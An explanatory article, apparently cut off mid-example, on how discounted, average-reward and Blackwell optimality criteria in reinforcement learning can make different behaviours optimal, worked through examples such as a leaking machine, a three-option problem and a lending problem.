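# How the choice between discounted, average-reward and Blackwell optimality changes which behaviour is optimal

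## Why a reward function alone does not say what is optimal

An optimality criterion is a rule for ranking ways of behaving when each produces an endless stream of rewards. Such rules are needed in operations research, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward function lists what each action earns in each situation, but it does not settle which behaviour is best, because somebody must also decide how a reward now compares with a reward a thousand steps from now. The most common of several reasonable criteria discounts later rewards. Another uses only the long-run average reward per step. A third, named after the statistician David Blackwell, requires a single way of behaving to be best under every sufficiently mild discount. The same rewards can make opposite behaviours optimal under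 different criteria.

The standard model here is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version described in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962), someone observes, say once a day, which of finitely many states a system is in and picks one of finitely many actions. The state and action together determine the immediate income and the probabilities of the next day's state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

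In a small MDP, a machine is either leaking or fixed. While it leaks, its owner can wait, which gives a reward of −0.5 and leaves it leaking, or repair it, which gives a reward of −100 and fixes it permanently from the next step on. Every reward in the fixed state is 0. This fully describes the MDP, but it is not enough to determine whether the owner should repair the machine.

If a task has a known end date, the reward function is enough to determine which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the factory closes after H steps. Letting the machine leak costs 0.5 × H in total and repairing it at once costs 100, so repairing is better when H is above 200. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, a finite task can simply add up its rewards without a discount. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in *Reinforcement Learning* that under a fixed deadline the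 best policy can change as the remaining time shrinks. Here, an owner with 150 steps left should leave the leak alone. Without an end date, there is no fixed H over which to compare total costs.

### Why adding up the rewards is not enough

For the leaking machine as it stands, the plain infinite sum of rewards happens to identify the best behaviour, which is to repair immediately. Never repairing totals minus infinity, while repairing after k steps of waiting totals −100 − 0.5k, which is highest at k = 0.

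But comparing total rewards stops working if the machine also earns its owner 1 per step, whatever its condition. The extra 1 arrives under every policy, so it should not affect the choice. Yet every total is now plus infinity, because a leaking machine nets 0.5 per step for ever and a fixed one nets 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat a comparison between two infinite totals as undefined. Infinite totals are typical when nothing is discounted, according to Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*.

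One natural fix is to prefer the stream whose running total eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead, which economists call the overtaking criterion. Jonsson gives an example where this fails. An agent makes one choice at the start, after which the system alternates between two states whatever the agent does. One choice yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, where c is a fixed number. If c = 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 for the first stream and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 for the second, and the lead changes at every step. The same happens for any c strictly between 0 and 2, so neither stream overtakes the other and no policy is optimal under this criterion.

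Even when the total reward is finite, it can fail to determine which behaviour is best. In a navigation task with a single reward of +1 for reaching the goal, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent maximising the undiscounted sum has no reason to get there sooner, because arriving after ten steps and arriving after ten thousand both give a total of 1.

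Presumably, one would like to give every period the same weight. With N periods, each gets 1/N. But as Chichilnisky (1997) explains in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, which is about generations of people, every period's weight shrinks to zero as N grows without limit. A criterion for endless streams therefore has to give something up, and the common criteria differ in what they give up.

### Discounted value, gain and Blackwell optimality

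Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards that a policy π collects starting from state s, and E for the expected value, since both the policy and the transitions may involve chance. Pick a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The discounted value of the policy is

V_γ(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ].

Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. If no reward exceeds R in size, the discounted sum cannot exceed R/(1−γ) in size, so every policy has a finite value and any two policies can be compared from a given state. A policy is discounted-optimal for γ if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The effective horizon, beyond which rewards have little effect on the value, is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. This is about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99.

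*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* treats the discount factor γ as part of the objective and warns against confusing it with a technical setting, such as the rate at which a robot samples its sensors. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore changes the problem, just as changing a reward would. Discounting also needs its own justification. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) accepts it for economic problems and for systems that may stop at any moment, but finds it hard to justify in many realistic AI domains, where a reward next year is not obviously worth less than one today.

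The second criterion drops the discount and looks at the average. The gain of a policy is

g(π, s) = the limit, as T grows without bound, of (1/T) × E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) ].

A gain-optimal policy has the highest gain from every state. The gain, too, is always finite, at least for policies that depend only on the current state. Discounting weights early costs more heavily, whereas averaging weights all times equally (*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, 2026), so only the behaviour a policy settles into can affect its gain. Any finite amount of reward goes to zero when divided by an ever larger T. In Jonsson's shuttling example, both choices have gain 1 however large c is, so an agent could turn down a first reward of a million and still be gain-optimal. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the gain "often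 too asymptotic".

Blackwell's own proposal was to treat the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones. In current terms, a policy π is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ₀ below 1 such that

V_γ(π, s) ≥ V_γ(π′, s) for every rival policy π′, every state s and every γ from γ₀ up to 1.

Blackwell optimality requires a single policy to be best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Such a policy exists in every finite MDP, and the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) goes roughly as follows. It is enough to consider policies that pick one definite action in each state. From any given state, the discounted value of each such policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the value curves of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross finitely many times. Because there are finitely many policies and states,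 there is some discount factor below 1 beyond which no curves cross and the ranking of policies stays fixed. A policy that is best beyond that point is Blackwell optimal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also gain-optimal, but many gain-optimal policies are not Blackwell optimal. Finer criteria, beginning with one called bias, lie between the two.

The point at which γ becomes close enough to 1 is called the Blackwell threshold. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, define it as the smallest number such that, for every discount factor above it, any discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal.

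In Jonsson's example, Blackwell optimality ranks two reward streams that the overtaking criterion cannot rank. The discounted value of the first stream minus that of the second is 2/(1+γ) − c. As γ approaches 1, the fraction falls towards 1 but stays above it, so choosing the first stream is Blackwell optimal when c is at most 1, and choosing the second is Blackwell optimal when c is larger.

Kaelbling and colleagues built a small environment in which the best choice depends on the optimality criterion, even though the rewards stay the same. The agent makes one decision at the start. The first option leads after two steps to a reward of 2 per step forever, the second after five steps to 10 per step, and the third after six steps to 11 per step. Over the next five steps alone, the options are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With discounting at γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and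 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. It overtakes the second under discounting once 11γ exceeds 10, so the Blackwell threshold for this problem is about 0.909, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the optimal policy.

### The leaking machine under each criterion

Back to the owner with the leak. Suppose the owner waits k steps and then repairs. The discounted value of doing so is

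−0.5/(1−γ) + γ^k × [ 0.5/(1−γ) − 100 ].

The first term is the value of never repairing. The bracket is the leak's total discounted cost minus the cost of the repair, and its sign determines whether repairing is worthwhile. At γ = 0.99 the endless leak costs 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the bracket is −50. Repairing at once has value −100, and waiting 100 steps first raises that to about −68. Each further step of delay raises the value a little more, but it stays below the −50 of never repairing, which is therefore the only optimal policy at this discount factor.

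| Policy | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.995 | Value at γ = 0.999 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Repair after 100 steps | −68.3 | −100 | −138.1 | 0 |
| Repair after a million steps | about −50 | −100 | about −500 | 0 |
| Never repair | −50 | −100 | −500 | −0.5 |

The average-reward criterion correctly ranks repairing the leak above never repairing it, but it does not distinguish between repairing now and repairing after any finite delay. Never repairing has gain −0.5 because the leak goes on for ever. Repairing has gain 0 because a single payment of 100 contributes nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. The losses from a finite delay also contribute nothing, so an owner who waits a million steps before repairing loses 500,000 to the leak and still has gain 0.

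The tie also holds if a policy is defined strictly, so that it depends only on the current state and cannot count to a million. Such a policy can still act at random. If it repairs with probability one in a million at each step, it waits 999,999 steps on average, and its gain is also 0.

Under Blackwell optimality the owner repairs now, and no other policy ties with that. The bracket changes sign when 0.5/(1−γ) = 100, which is at γ = 0.995, where all the policies in the table are worth −100. Above that value, every step of delay makes things worse, so 0.995 is the Blackwell threshold. A leak of 0.5 per step takes 200 steps to cost as much as the repair, and 200 steps is the effective horizon at γ = 0.995. In general, if a leak costs less per step than the repair costs once, the threshold is 1 − (leak cost per step / repair cost).

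Adding 1 to the owner's reward at every step made the plain sum unusable, but it doesn't change how the discounted and average-reward criteria rank the policies. It raises every discounted value by 1/(1−γ) and every gain by 1.

Whether the answer at γ = 0.99 is a mistake depends on where the 0.99 came from. Suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that someone scraps the machine, whatever the owner does. The machine then lasts 100 steps on average and loses an expected 50 to the leak, so paying 100 to prevent that would not be worthwhile. The expected undiscounted reward of such a machine exactly equals the discounted value at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher separate discount factors of this kind, which describe something real in the environment, from artificial ones, which people add to keep the sums finite or to make the mathematics and the learning easier. Artificial ones are common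 because they help in practice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that learning with neural networks is generally much more stable with a lowered discount factor, even when the objective itself includes no discounting. If the machine really will run for ever, and its owner chose 0.99 because training went more smoothly, the answer is right for a machine that might be scrapped at any step but wrong for the owner's.

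### What "intuitively optimal" will mean

To say that a criterion gets the leaking machine wrong is to hold it against some idea of what doing the job well would look like. In the comparisons below, "intuitively optimal" is shorthand for behaviour that passes four tests:

- Finish worthwhile work. If the leak will otherwise go on for ever, someone should repair it at some point.
- Do not waste time. Repairing after a million pointless steps is worse than repairing now.
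- Do not trade a large lasting good for a small early one.
- Do not accept an enormous loss for a negligible lasting gain.

These are working tests that nobody has proved. They depend mostly on the words "worthwhile", "large" and "negligible", none of which has a formula. The tests only need to judge clear cases, and they are good enough for that.

People want language models that reason before answering to be correct without taking longer than necessary. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With no discount, the expected reward is the probability of being right, so a short solution and a long one tie if they are equally reliable. The paper proves that, within any finite set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal one has the highest success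 rate and, among the policies that share that rate, takes the fewest steps on average when it succeeds. When Ayoub and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, with a discount on its reasoning, its answers to grade-school mathematics problems shrank from 218 to 170 tokens on average. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 91.07% against 91.06%. They had picked the discount from among those that preserved accuracy in training, so the result shows that a suitable γ exists for this task, not that any mild discount will work. In a sweep on a smaller model, heavier discounting shortened the answers further and could reduce accuracy.

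The other two tests are harder to satisfy together, and Chichilnisky names the failure of each. A criterion such as the discounted sum is a "dictatorship of the present" because, whenever it prefers one stream to another, nothing that happens after some finite date could reverse the preference. A "dictatorship of the future" ignores what happens in any finite number of periods, as the long-run average does. Chichilnisky was asking how a society should treat its descendants, but the formal point applies to any endless stream of rewards.

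Blackwell optimality also has the second problem. If the machine's leak costs 0.0001 per step and the repair costs a million, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.9999999999. That is still below 1, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is to repair at once, even though the owner would take ten billion steps to recover the money.

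## How discounting makes short-sighted and hasty behaviour optimal

Ordinary discounting errs in the opposite direction from Blackwell optimality, because under any fixed γ even a permanent improvement has only finite value. An extra reward of 1 per step forever, starting on the next step, is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 9, so it is optimal under discounting to give up the permanent extra reward for a single reward of 10 now. A policy that makes such trades is myopic because it sacrifices a large lasting benefit for a small early one.

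### The three-option problem, worked through

The small environment that Kaelbling and colleagues built turns on exactly this trade. Counting the decision as step 0, its options pay 2 per step from step 2, 10 from step 5 and 11 from step 6. A stream of c per step that starts at step k has the discounted value cγ^k/(1−γ), so the three options are worth

- first: 2γ²/(1−γ)
- second: 10γ⁵/(1−γ)
- third: 11γ⁶/(1−γ)

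At γ = 0.9 these formulas reproduce the values that Kaelbling and colleagues report. The denominators are equal, so only the numerators matter for the ranking. The second option passes the first when 10γ⁵ exceeds 2γ², which means γ³ above 0.2, or γ above about 0.585. The third passes the second at the Blackwell threshold, about 0.909. (The first and third options tie at about 0.653, but the second is ahead of both there, so the optimal choice doesn't change.)

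When γ is below 0.585, the optimal agent takes 2 per step forever, although waiting four more steps would give it 11 per step. Between 0.585 and 0.909, it chooses the second option over the third, which gains it 10 at step 5 but loses it 1 at every later step. After 1,000 steps the agent is 984 behind, and the gap keeps growing without limit. This mistake is harder to see in the discounted values. At γ = 0.9 they differ by only 0.6, about 1% of the total, and the second option has the higher value.

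Kaelbling and colleagues also compare the options under a fixed deadline, but they wrongly state that the second option is optimal over 1,000 steps. Over the first h steps, for any h of at least 6, the options earn 2(h−2), 10(h−5) and 11(h−6). With h = 1,000, they earn 1,996, 9,950 and 10,934, so the third option is best. It draws level with the second at 16 steps, when both have earned 110, and leads from then on. Kaelbling and colleagues are right that the first option is best at γ = 0.2, where the values are 0.1, 0.004 and 0.0009.

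The short deadline has a smaller inconsistency. The paper's formula adds up rewards from step 0 to step h inclusive, which for h = 5 would give 8, 10 and 0 and make the second option best. The printed totals, 6, 0 and 0, count only steps 0 to 4. These inconsistencies don't undermine the main point that the criterion can change the answer, but correcting them changes which criteria disagree. A long deadline and the long-run average both favour the third option, while discounting at 0.9 does not.

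The agent in that problem chooses only once, but in an example from Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* it chooses repeatedly. From one state, a left-hand loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0 before returning to the start, and a right-hand loop gives 0 and then 2. The discounted value of a lap is 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the left loop is optimal whenever γ is below 0.5. The agent then goes left on every lap, forever collecting half the reward it could in order to receive each reward one step sooner.

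### Why raising γ does not always help

In both examples, the optimal policy switches at a few values of γ and stays the same between them. Feinberg and He (2026) state in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that, for every finite MDP, finitely many points divide the range of γ into intervals within which the set of optimal policies stays the same. At a dividing point, the policies from the intervals on either side tie. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the division into intervals to Smallwood (1966). There are finitely many intervals because the policies' values cross only finitely many times as γ varies, which is also the fact used to prove that Blackwell-optimal policies exist.

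Unlike the optimal policy, the optimal discounted value changes continuously with γ, and Feinberg and He bound how fast it can change. So an engineer who raises γ slowly and watches only this value will see no jump when the optimal behaviour changes completely.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, as the discount factor γ rises, a switch in the optimal policy need not be from a hastier policy to a more patient one. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately and stop, or take nothing now, 6 on the next step and −8 on the step after that. The second option has the discounted value 6γ − 8γ², which equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and at γ = 1/2. (A third action never does better than the first.) Below 1/4, the agent takes the 1 because the 6 is discounted too heavily to make the second option worthwhile. Between 1/4 and 1/2, it goes for the 6 because the −8, a step later, still counts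 for too little to deter it. Above 1/2, the −8 counts for enough that the agent goes back to taking the 1.

Here, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the agent's undiscounted total reward from 1 to −2. The agent now gives the delayed reward enough weight to pursue it, but still gives the penalty that follows too little weight to avoid it.

There is no limit to how many times the optimal policy can switch as the discount factor γ changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen switching points, there is an MDP with two policies in which the optimal policy switches at exactly those points. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. The other leads through a chain of states whose discounted rewards add up to a polynomial in γ. If the chain is long enough, its rewards can be chosen so that the polynomial crosses 1 at each switching point. For example, rewards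 of about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60, in that order, produce switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Someone who tunes γ by trial and finds the same behaviour at two settings cannot assume that every setting between them also produces it. In the example with the 6 and the 8, γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 produce the same behaviour, but γ = 0.4 does not. Similarly, Dewanto and Gallagher note that the error from using too low a discount factor does not necessarily shrink steadily as the factor rises.

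### How far ahead is 0.99?

A discount factor applies per step, so how fast it discounts rewards in real time depends on how long a step lasts. A reward retains γ^n of its value after n steps and falls to a tenth of its value after log 0.1 / log γ steps, which is about 229 steps for γ = 0.99. Knox recommends converting such numbers into real time and does so for self-driving cars, where a step often lasts 100 milliseconds. The table gives these figures and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

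| γ | Effective horizon | Value down to 10% | Value down to 1% | Value down to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 2.19 s | 4.37 s | 6.56 s |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 22.9 s | 45.8 s | 68.7 s |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, at ten steps per second, a collision one minute away counts for only about 0.24% as much as an immediate one. If the penalty for a collision is 100, it is optimal for the car to accept that later collision in exchange for a reward of 0.25 now.

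Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count towards the discounted sum. For γ close to 1, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it, and a large enough reward can matter even from well outside. In the three-option problem, the second option gives its first reward only at step 5, but it gives five times as much reward as the first option. It therefore overtakes the first option at γ = 0.585, where the effective horizon is only 2.4 steps.

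Changing the length of a step without changing γ changes the task. Suppose engineers speed up the car's controller so that it acts every 10 milliseconds, but leave γ at 0.99. The 10% point drops from 22.9 seconds to 2.29 seconds, making the car ten times as short-sighted. To keep the same preferences over real time, they would have to raise the old discount factor to the power (new step length / old step length), which gives 0.99^0.1, or about 0.9990. They would also have to rescale any reward that accrues per step, since there are now ten times as many steps per second.

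### Speed against success

Discounting affects a choice only when the options differ in timing. Suppose a task always ends at step H, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every policy's value is then its probability of success times γ^H, so the most reliable policy is optimal at any γ above 0. If the task instead ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, a policy that succeeds with probability p at step n has value pγ^n, so a faster policy can have a higher value than a more reliable one.

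Suppose an agent has one attempt at a task and can use either of two methods. The quick method finishes at step 10 and works 90% of the time. The careful method finishes at step 100 and works 99% of the time. The careful method is better only when 0.99γ^100 exceeds 0.9γ^10, which requires γ to be above about 0.9989.

| γ | Quick method (90% at step 10) | Careful method (99% at step 100) |
|---|---|---|
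| 0.99 | 0.814 | 0.362 |
| 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.900 | 0.990 |

At γ = 0.99, the quick method would stay optimal even if it worked only 41% of the time. The agent would accept 59 failures in 100 attempts rather than take another 90 steps per attempt to cut that to one. The 0.9989 threshold is high by current standards. Knox reports that the algorithms in the deep reinforcement learning papers he has seen use discount factors of at most 0.999, and usually at most 0.99.

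This result depends heavily on the agent having only one attempt. If failure sent the agent back to the start, two quick attempts would give a 99% chance of success by step 20, and rushing would be sensible at any discount factor. The distortion is serious when failure is final, as with a crash or a broken part.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, put a limit on how large it can get. They train several agents together, each with a goal such as reaching a target before the episode ends without ever colliding, and each agent whose goal holds at the end of an episode receives 1. If no episode lasts more than H steps, a success always counts for something between γ^H and 1, so

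γ^H × (probability of success) ≤ discounted value ≤ probability of success.

From this they derive a rule for choosing γ. If γ is at least (1−ξ)^(1/H), the discounted value of every policy is within ξ of its probability of success. For a single agent, the discounted-optimal policy's probability of success is then at most ξ below the highest that any available policy achieves.

The rule is nearly tight for the two methods above. They differ by nine percentage points and the longer one takes 100 steps, so the rule gives a minimum γ of 0.91^(1/100), or about 0.99906, while the true switch is at 0.99894. For small ξ, the rule means that 1−γ must be below about ξ/H. A tolerance of one percentage point therefore requires γ of about 0.9999 in a task of 100 steps, and about 0.999999 in a task of 10,000. Adalat and colleagues point out that one can also set γ = 1, which removes the distortion and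 still gives finite returns because every episode ends.

The same product of task length and 1−γ appears in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024), which bounds how far a policy learned with discounting can fall short of the highest undiscounted total reward. Part of the bound vanishes as learning becomes exact, but another part, proportional to the longest possible episode length times 1−γ, remains however well the agent learns. If the agent can loop forever, the longest episode is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

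Yin and colleagues go further and argue that raising γ can be useless in such cases, but their example doesn't quite support this. In state A, the agent gets a reward of −1 at each step, whether it stays or moves to B. From B, it can finish with a reward of −1 or return to A with a reward of γ. Starting from A, circling between the two states forever has a discounted value of −1, whereas moving to B and finishing has a value of −1−γ. Circling is therefore optimal for every γ below 1, even though each lap loses 1−γ before discounting and the undiscounted total goes to minus infinity.

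But the payment for returning to A is itself γ, so changing the discount factor also changes the reward. If the payment is fixed at 0.9, circling is optimal only up to a γ of about 0.966, and above that the agent should finish. Raising γ enough therefore makes finishing optimal in this example when rewards are fixed, although the designer can't tell in advance how far to raise it.

More worryingly for reward designers, Yin and colleagues also show that adding the same bonus or penalty to the end of every episode can change how episodes rank under discounting. Without discounting, the addition leaves the ranking of all finite episodes unchanged. With discounting, it affects the return of a shorter episode more because it arrives sooner. For any two finite episodes of different lengths, some end value reverses their undiscounted order. Yin and colleagues propose using this effect to repair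 the discounted ranking, by tuning the end value until it matches the undiscounted one.

In the task with the two methods, a penalty of 0.85 for finishing makes the careful method better than the quick one at γ = 0.99, with values of 0.051 and 0.045 respectively. But this fix is sensitive to the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 0.8, the quick method is better again, and if it is more than 0.99, the best policy is never to finish.

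Discounting is sometimes used deliberately to encourage speed. Ayoub and colleagues used it to train language models to reason more briefly, discounting the reward for a correct answer but not the separate rewards for correct formatting. The discount has to be mild because even at γ = 0.9999 per token, an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning increase the expected discounted reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than about a tenth of its current value, say from 80% to over 88%.

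Knox would leave discounting out of every task that ends. He argues that people do not judge outcomes by exponential discounting, and that a discounted total is harder for a person to read. To reward reaching a goal quickly, he prefers −1 per step, so the undiscounted total is minus the number of steps taken. The two methods can be compared in a similar way. If success earns a reward of 1 and each step subtracts c, with no discounting, the quick method is worth 0.9 − 10c and the careful one 0.99 − 100c, so the careful one is better if c is below 0.001. A person can judge whether avoiding a step of delay is worth a tenth of a percentage point of reliability, but few people could judge a discount factor of 0.9989 in the same way.

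### When the discount is real

Discounting can still be appropriate, depending on what γ represents. Kaelbling and colleagues list three ways to interpret it: as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Under the first two interpretations, γ describes a fact about the world, and the policies that looked short-sighted above can be exactly right.

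The leaking machine that someone might scrap at any step is an example of the survival reading. This reading matches discounting exactly because the agent collects a reward t steps away only if the process survives t steps, which has probability γ^t. In the three-option problem with a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the second option gives the highest total reward on average, 59.0 compared with 58.5 for the third. The third option's rewards are larger but start a step later, and 10% of the processes that reach step 5 stop before step 6.

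Dewanto and Gallagher note that a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step. At γ = 0.99 the rate is about 1.01%, which is unremarkable if a step is a year. If a step is 100 milliseconds, however, money would grow about 416-fold every minute. If γ is instead read as the probability of surviving each step, a car with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second has an expected remaining life of 10 seconds. No actual car faces such an interest rate or such a short expected life, so a γ of 0.99 is an artificial discount in this case.

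Even where the process really can stop at any moment, a single γ is right only if the agent can't influence the risk. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may be inaccurate when termination depends on the state or the action, and the error can be large. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step in normal use and has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Gentle use earns 0.9 per step and cuts the risk to 0.1%. Normal use earns 100 on average before the breakdown, and gentle use earns 900. But if a designer observes the 1% risk and sets γ = 0.99 for both, the calculated values are 100 for normal use and 90 for gentle use, so normal use becomes optimal. The designer can fix this by putting the breakdown into the transition probabilities, as a move to a state with zero reward from then on, so that an action's value includes its effect on the risk.

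## How average reward makes wasted time free

Average reward avoids the short-sightedness that a low γ causes, and it has no discount factor to tune. But an owner who maximises gain has no reason to use a machine gently, even if gentle use would make it earn nine times as much before it breaks down. After the breakdown it earns 0 for ever, so its gain is 0 either way.

### Why finite losses drop out

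Changing the rewards at finitely many steps doesn't change the gain, however large the changes are, because their fixed total divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

Dithering, which means wasting time before doing the right thing, doesn't lower the gain either. If an agent idles for k steps and then behaves as it would have from the start, its total reward over T steps changes by at most 2kR, where R is the size of the largest reward. Divided by T, this change goes to zero as T grows.

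An agent can waste time forever without lowering its gain if the wasted steps become rare enough. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step but idle, earning nothing, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its total loss grows without limit, but it misses only 20 of the first million rewards, and its gain is still 1.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and states that reordering the rewards never changes the gain. This is true if no reward moves by more than some fixed number of steps, but not in general. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... averages 1/2. The same rewards in the order 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ... average 1/3, because each successive 1 is delayed by more steps than the last.

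Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, give a two-state example in which every policy that depends only on the current state has a gain of −1. The policies earn different rewards before they settle down, and a discounted agent picks the better one only if γ is above 10/11. The usual tie-breaker is bias, the total by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain before it settles down. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes bias as a further criterion for policies with equal gain.

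Bias also helps to show how long it takes for a difference in gain to matter. Call the gap between a policy's bias from its best starting state and from its worst the span. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves that a policy's expected total over T steps lies within one span of T times its gain. It follows that the policy with the higher gain must be ahead once

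T > (sum of the two spans) / (difference in gain).

For the leaking machine, repairing at once has a span of 100, never repairing has a span of 0, and the gains differ by 0.5. The formula gives 200 steps, which is exactly the break-even point.

### When success and failure tie

A task that ends is often turned into an endless one by adding a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Every policy then has gain 0 because the agent collects only a finite amount of reward before the end, as Dewanto and Gallagher note in their comparison of the discounted and average-reward criteria.

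The quick method (90% reliable) and the careful one (99%) both have gain 0. So does a method that always fails, even if it also does a million points of damage on the way. *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* mentions a milder version of the problem, in which all the policies reach the goal with different total rewards but have the same gain.

If the agent can avoid finishing, the gain distinguishes some policies. With a reward of −1 per step until the goal, never finishing has gain −1 and finishing has gain 0, so a gain-optimal agent must finish, but finishing in ten steps has the same gain as finishing in ten million. If the agent instead earns 0.01 per step until it completes the task and 1,000 for completing it, never completing it is gain-optimal, because this has gain 0.01, while a single reward of any size averages out to 0 over an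 infinite run.

### Learning as slowly as one likes

Wasted time can also be time spent not learning. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies decisions whose outcome is visible only after a yes. In the lending version, every applicant repays with the same unknown probability p. A loan earns 1−c if the applicant repays and −c otherwise, and a refusal earns 0. Lending is therefore worthwhile when p is above c, but a lender who refuses everyone never finds out. The state in this problem is the lender's belief, which consists of the number n of outcomes seen so far and the share of them that were repayments. (Both include some imaginary outcomes that stand for the lender's initial opinion.)

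Wei proves that, with discounting, the optimal policy is a stopping rule. For each n, the lender lends as long as the share of repayments is above a cutoff. The cutoff starts low and rises towards c as n grows, so the lender tolerates a lower share of repayments early on. A refusal brings no new information, so after the first one the lender's belief stays the same and the lender refuses every later applicant.

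How soon the lender stops depends on γ. Suppose c = 0.8 and the lender initially considers every value of p equally likely. The first loan has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Even if that loan revealed p exactly, lending afterwards only when p is above 0.8 would earn an expected 0.02 per step. At γ = 0.9 that is worth at most 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, which is less than the expected loss of 0.3, so the lender never makes a loan, even though it believes there is a 20% chance that lending is profitable.

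At γ = 0.99, lending is worth trying. Even the simple plan of stopping if any of the first ten loans defaults, and otherwise lending forever, has an expected value of about 0.63. But under this plan, one unlucky default can end lending to a population that nearly always repays.

Wei finds that, under average reward, optimal policies lend with positive probability in every belief state. The lender therefore keeps learning until p is known, and the cost of learning has no effect on the average. But the theorem sets no lower bound on the probability of lending. Wei notes that it does not distinguish a policy that always lends from one that lends at random with some fixed probability.

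However, lending with positive probability is not enough. If p is below c, a lender who always lends has gain p − c, which is worse than the gain of 0 from refusing everyone. The lender must also use the outcomes of past loans to decide when to lend. For example, the lender can lend whenever the share of repayments exceeds c, and otherwise lend with probability δ/(n+1), for some δ between 0 and 1. This lender sees infinitely many outcomes, so the share converges to p. If p is above c, the lender eventually lends to everyone and has gain p − c. If p is below c, loans become ever rarer and the gain is 0. These are the highest possible gains in each case, for any δ.

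If δ is one in a million, then after nine outcomes with a low share of repayments, this lender turns away about ten million applicants, on average, before making the next loan. If p is 0.95, the lender loses about 1.5 million in reward, yet the policy is still gain-optimal. Wei also sketches a more sensible approach with the same gain, in which the lender accepts everyone during an opening phase that takes up a shrinking share of the total time, and then applies the cutoff c.

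### A lead that comes too late

Gain can favour a policy even when its advantage takes longer than a lifetime to appear. In an example from Denis, an agent can stay put and receive a tiny reward ε per step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step. Walking has gain 1 and staying has gain ε, so walking is gain-optimal for every H. Denis finds it hard to see why anyone would stay, "aside from laziness". This is persuasive if H is 100, but if a step is a day and H is 100,000, walking brings no reward for 274 years, and staying seems sensible for anyone who won't live that long.

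In Denis's example one can at least see the long walk. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, give a family of examples with nothing so visible. A system starts in state 1. At each step it moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability p, and from state 2 back to state 1 with probability p′, whatever the agent does. The early-paying policy earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The late-paying policy earns 1 per step in state 2 and nothing in state 1. (An agent that could switch freely would earn 1 all the time, so the comparison makes sense only if the agent has to commit to one policy at the start.)

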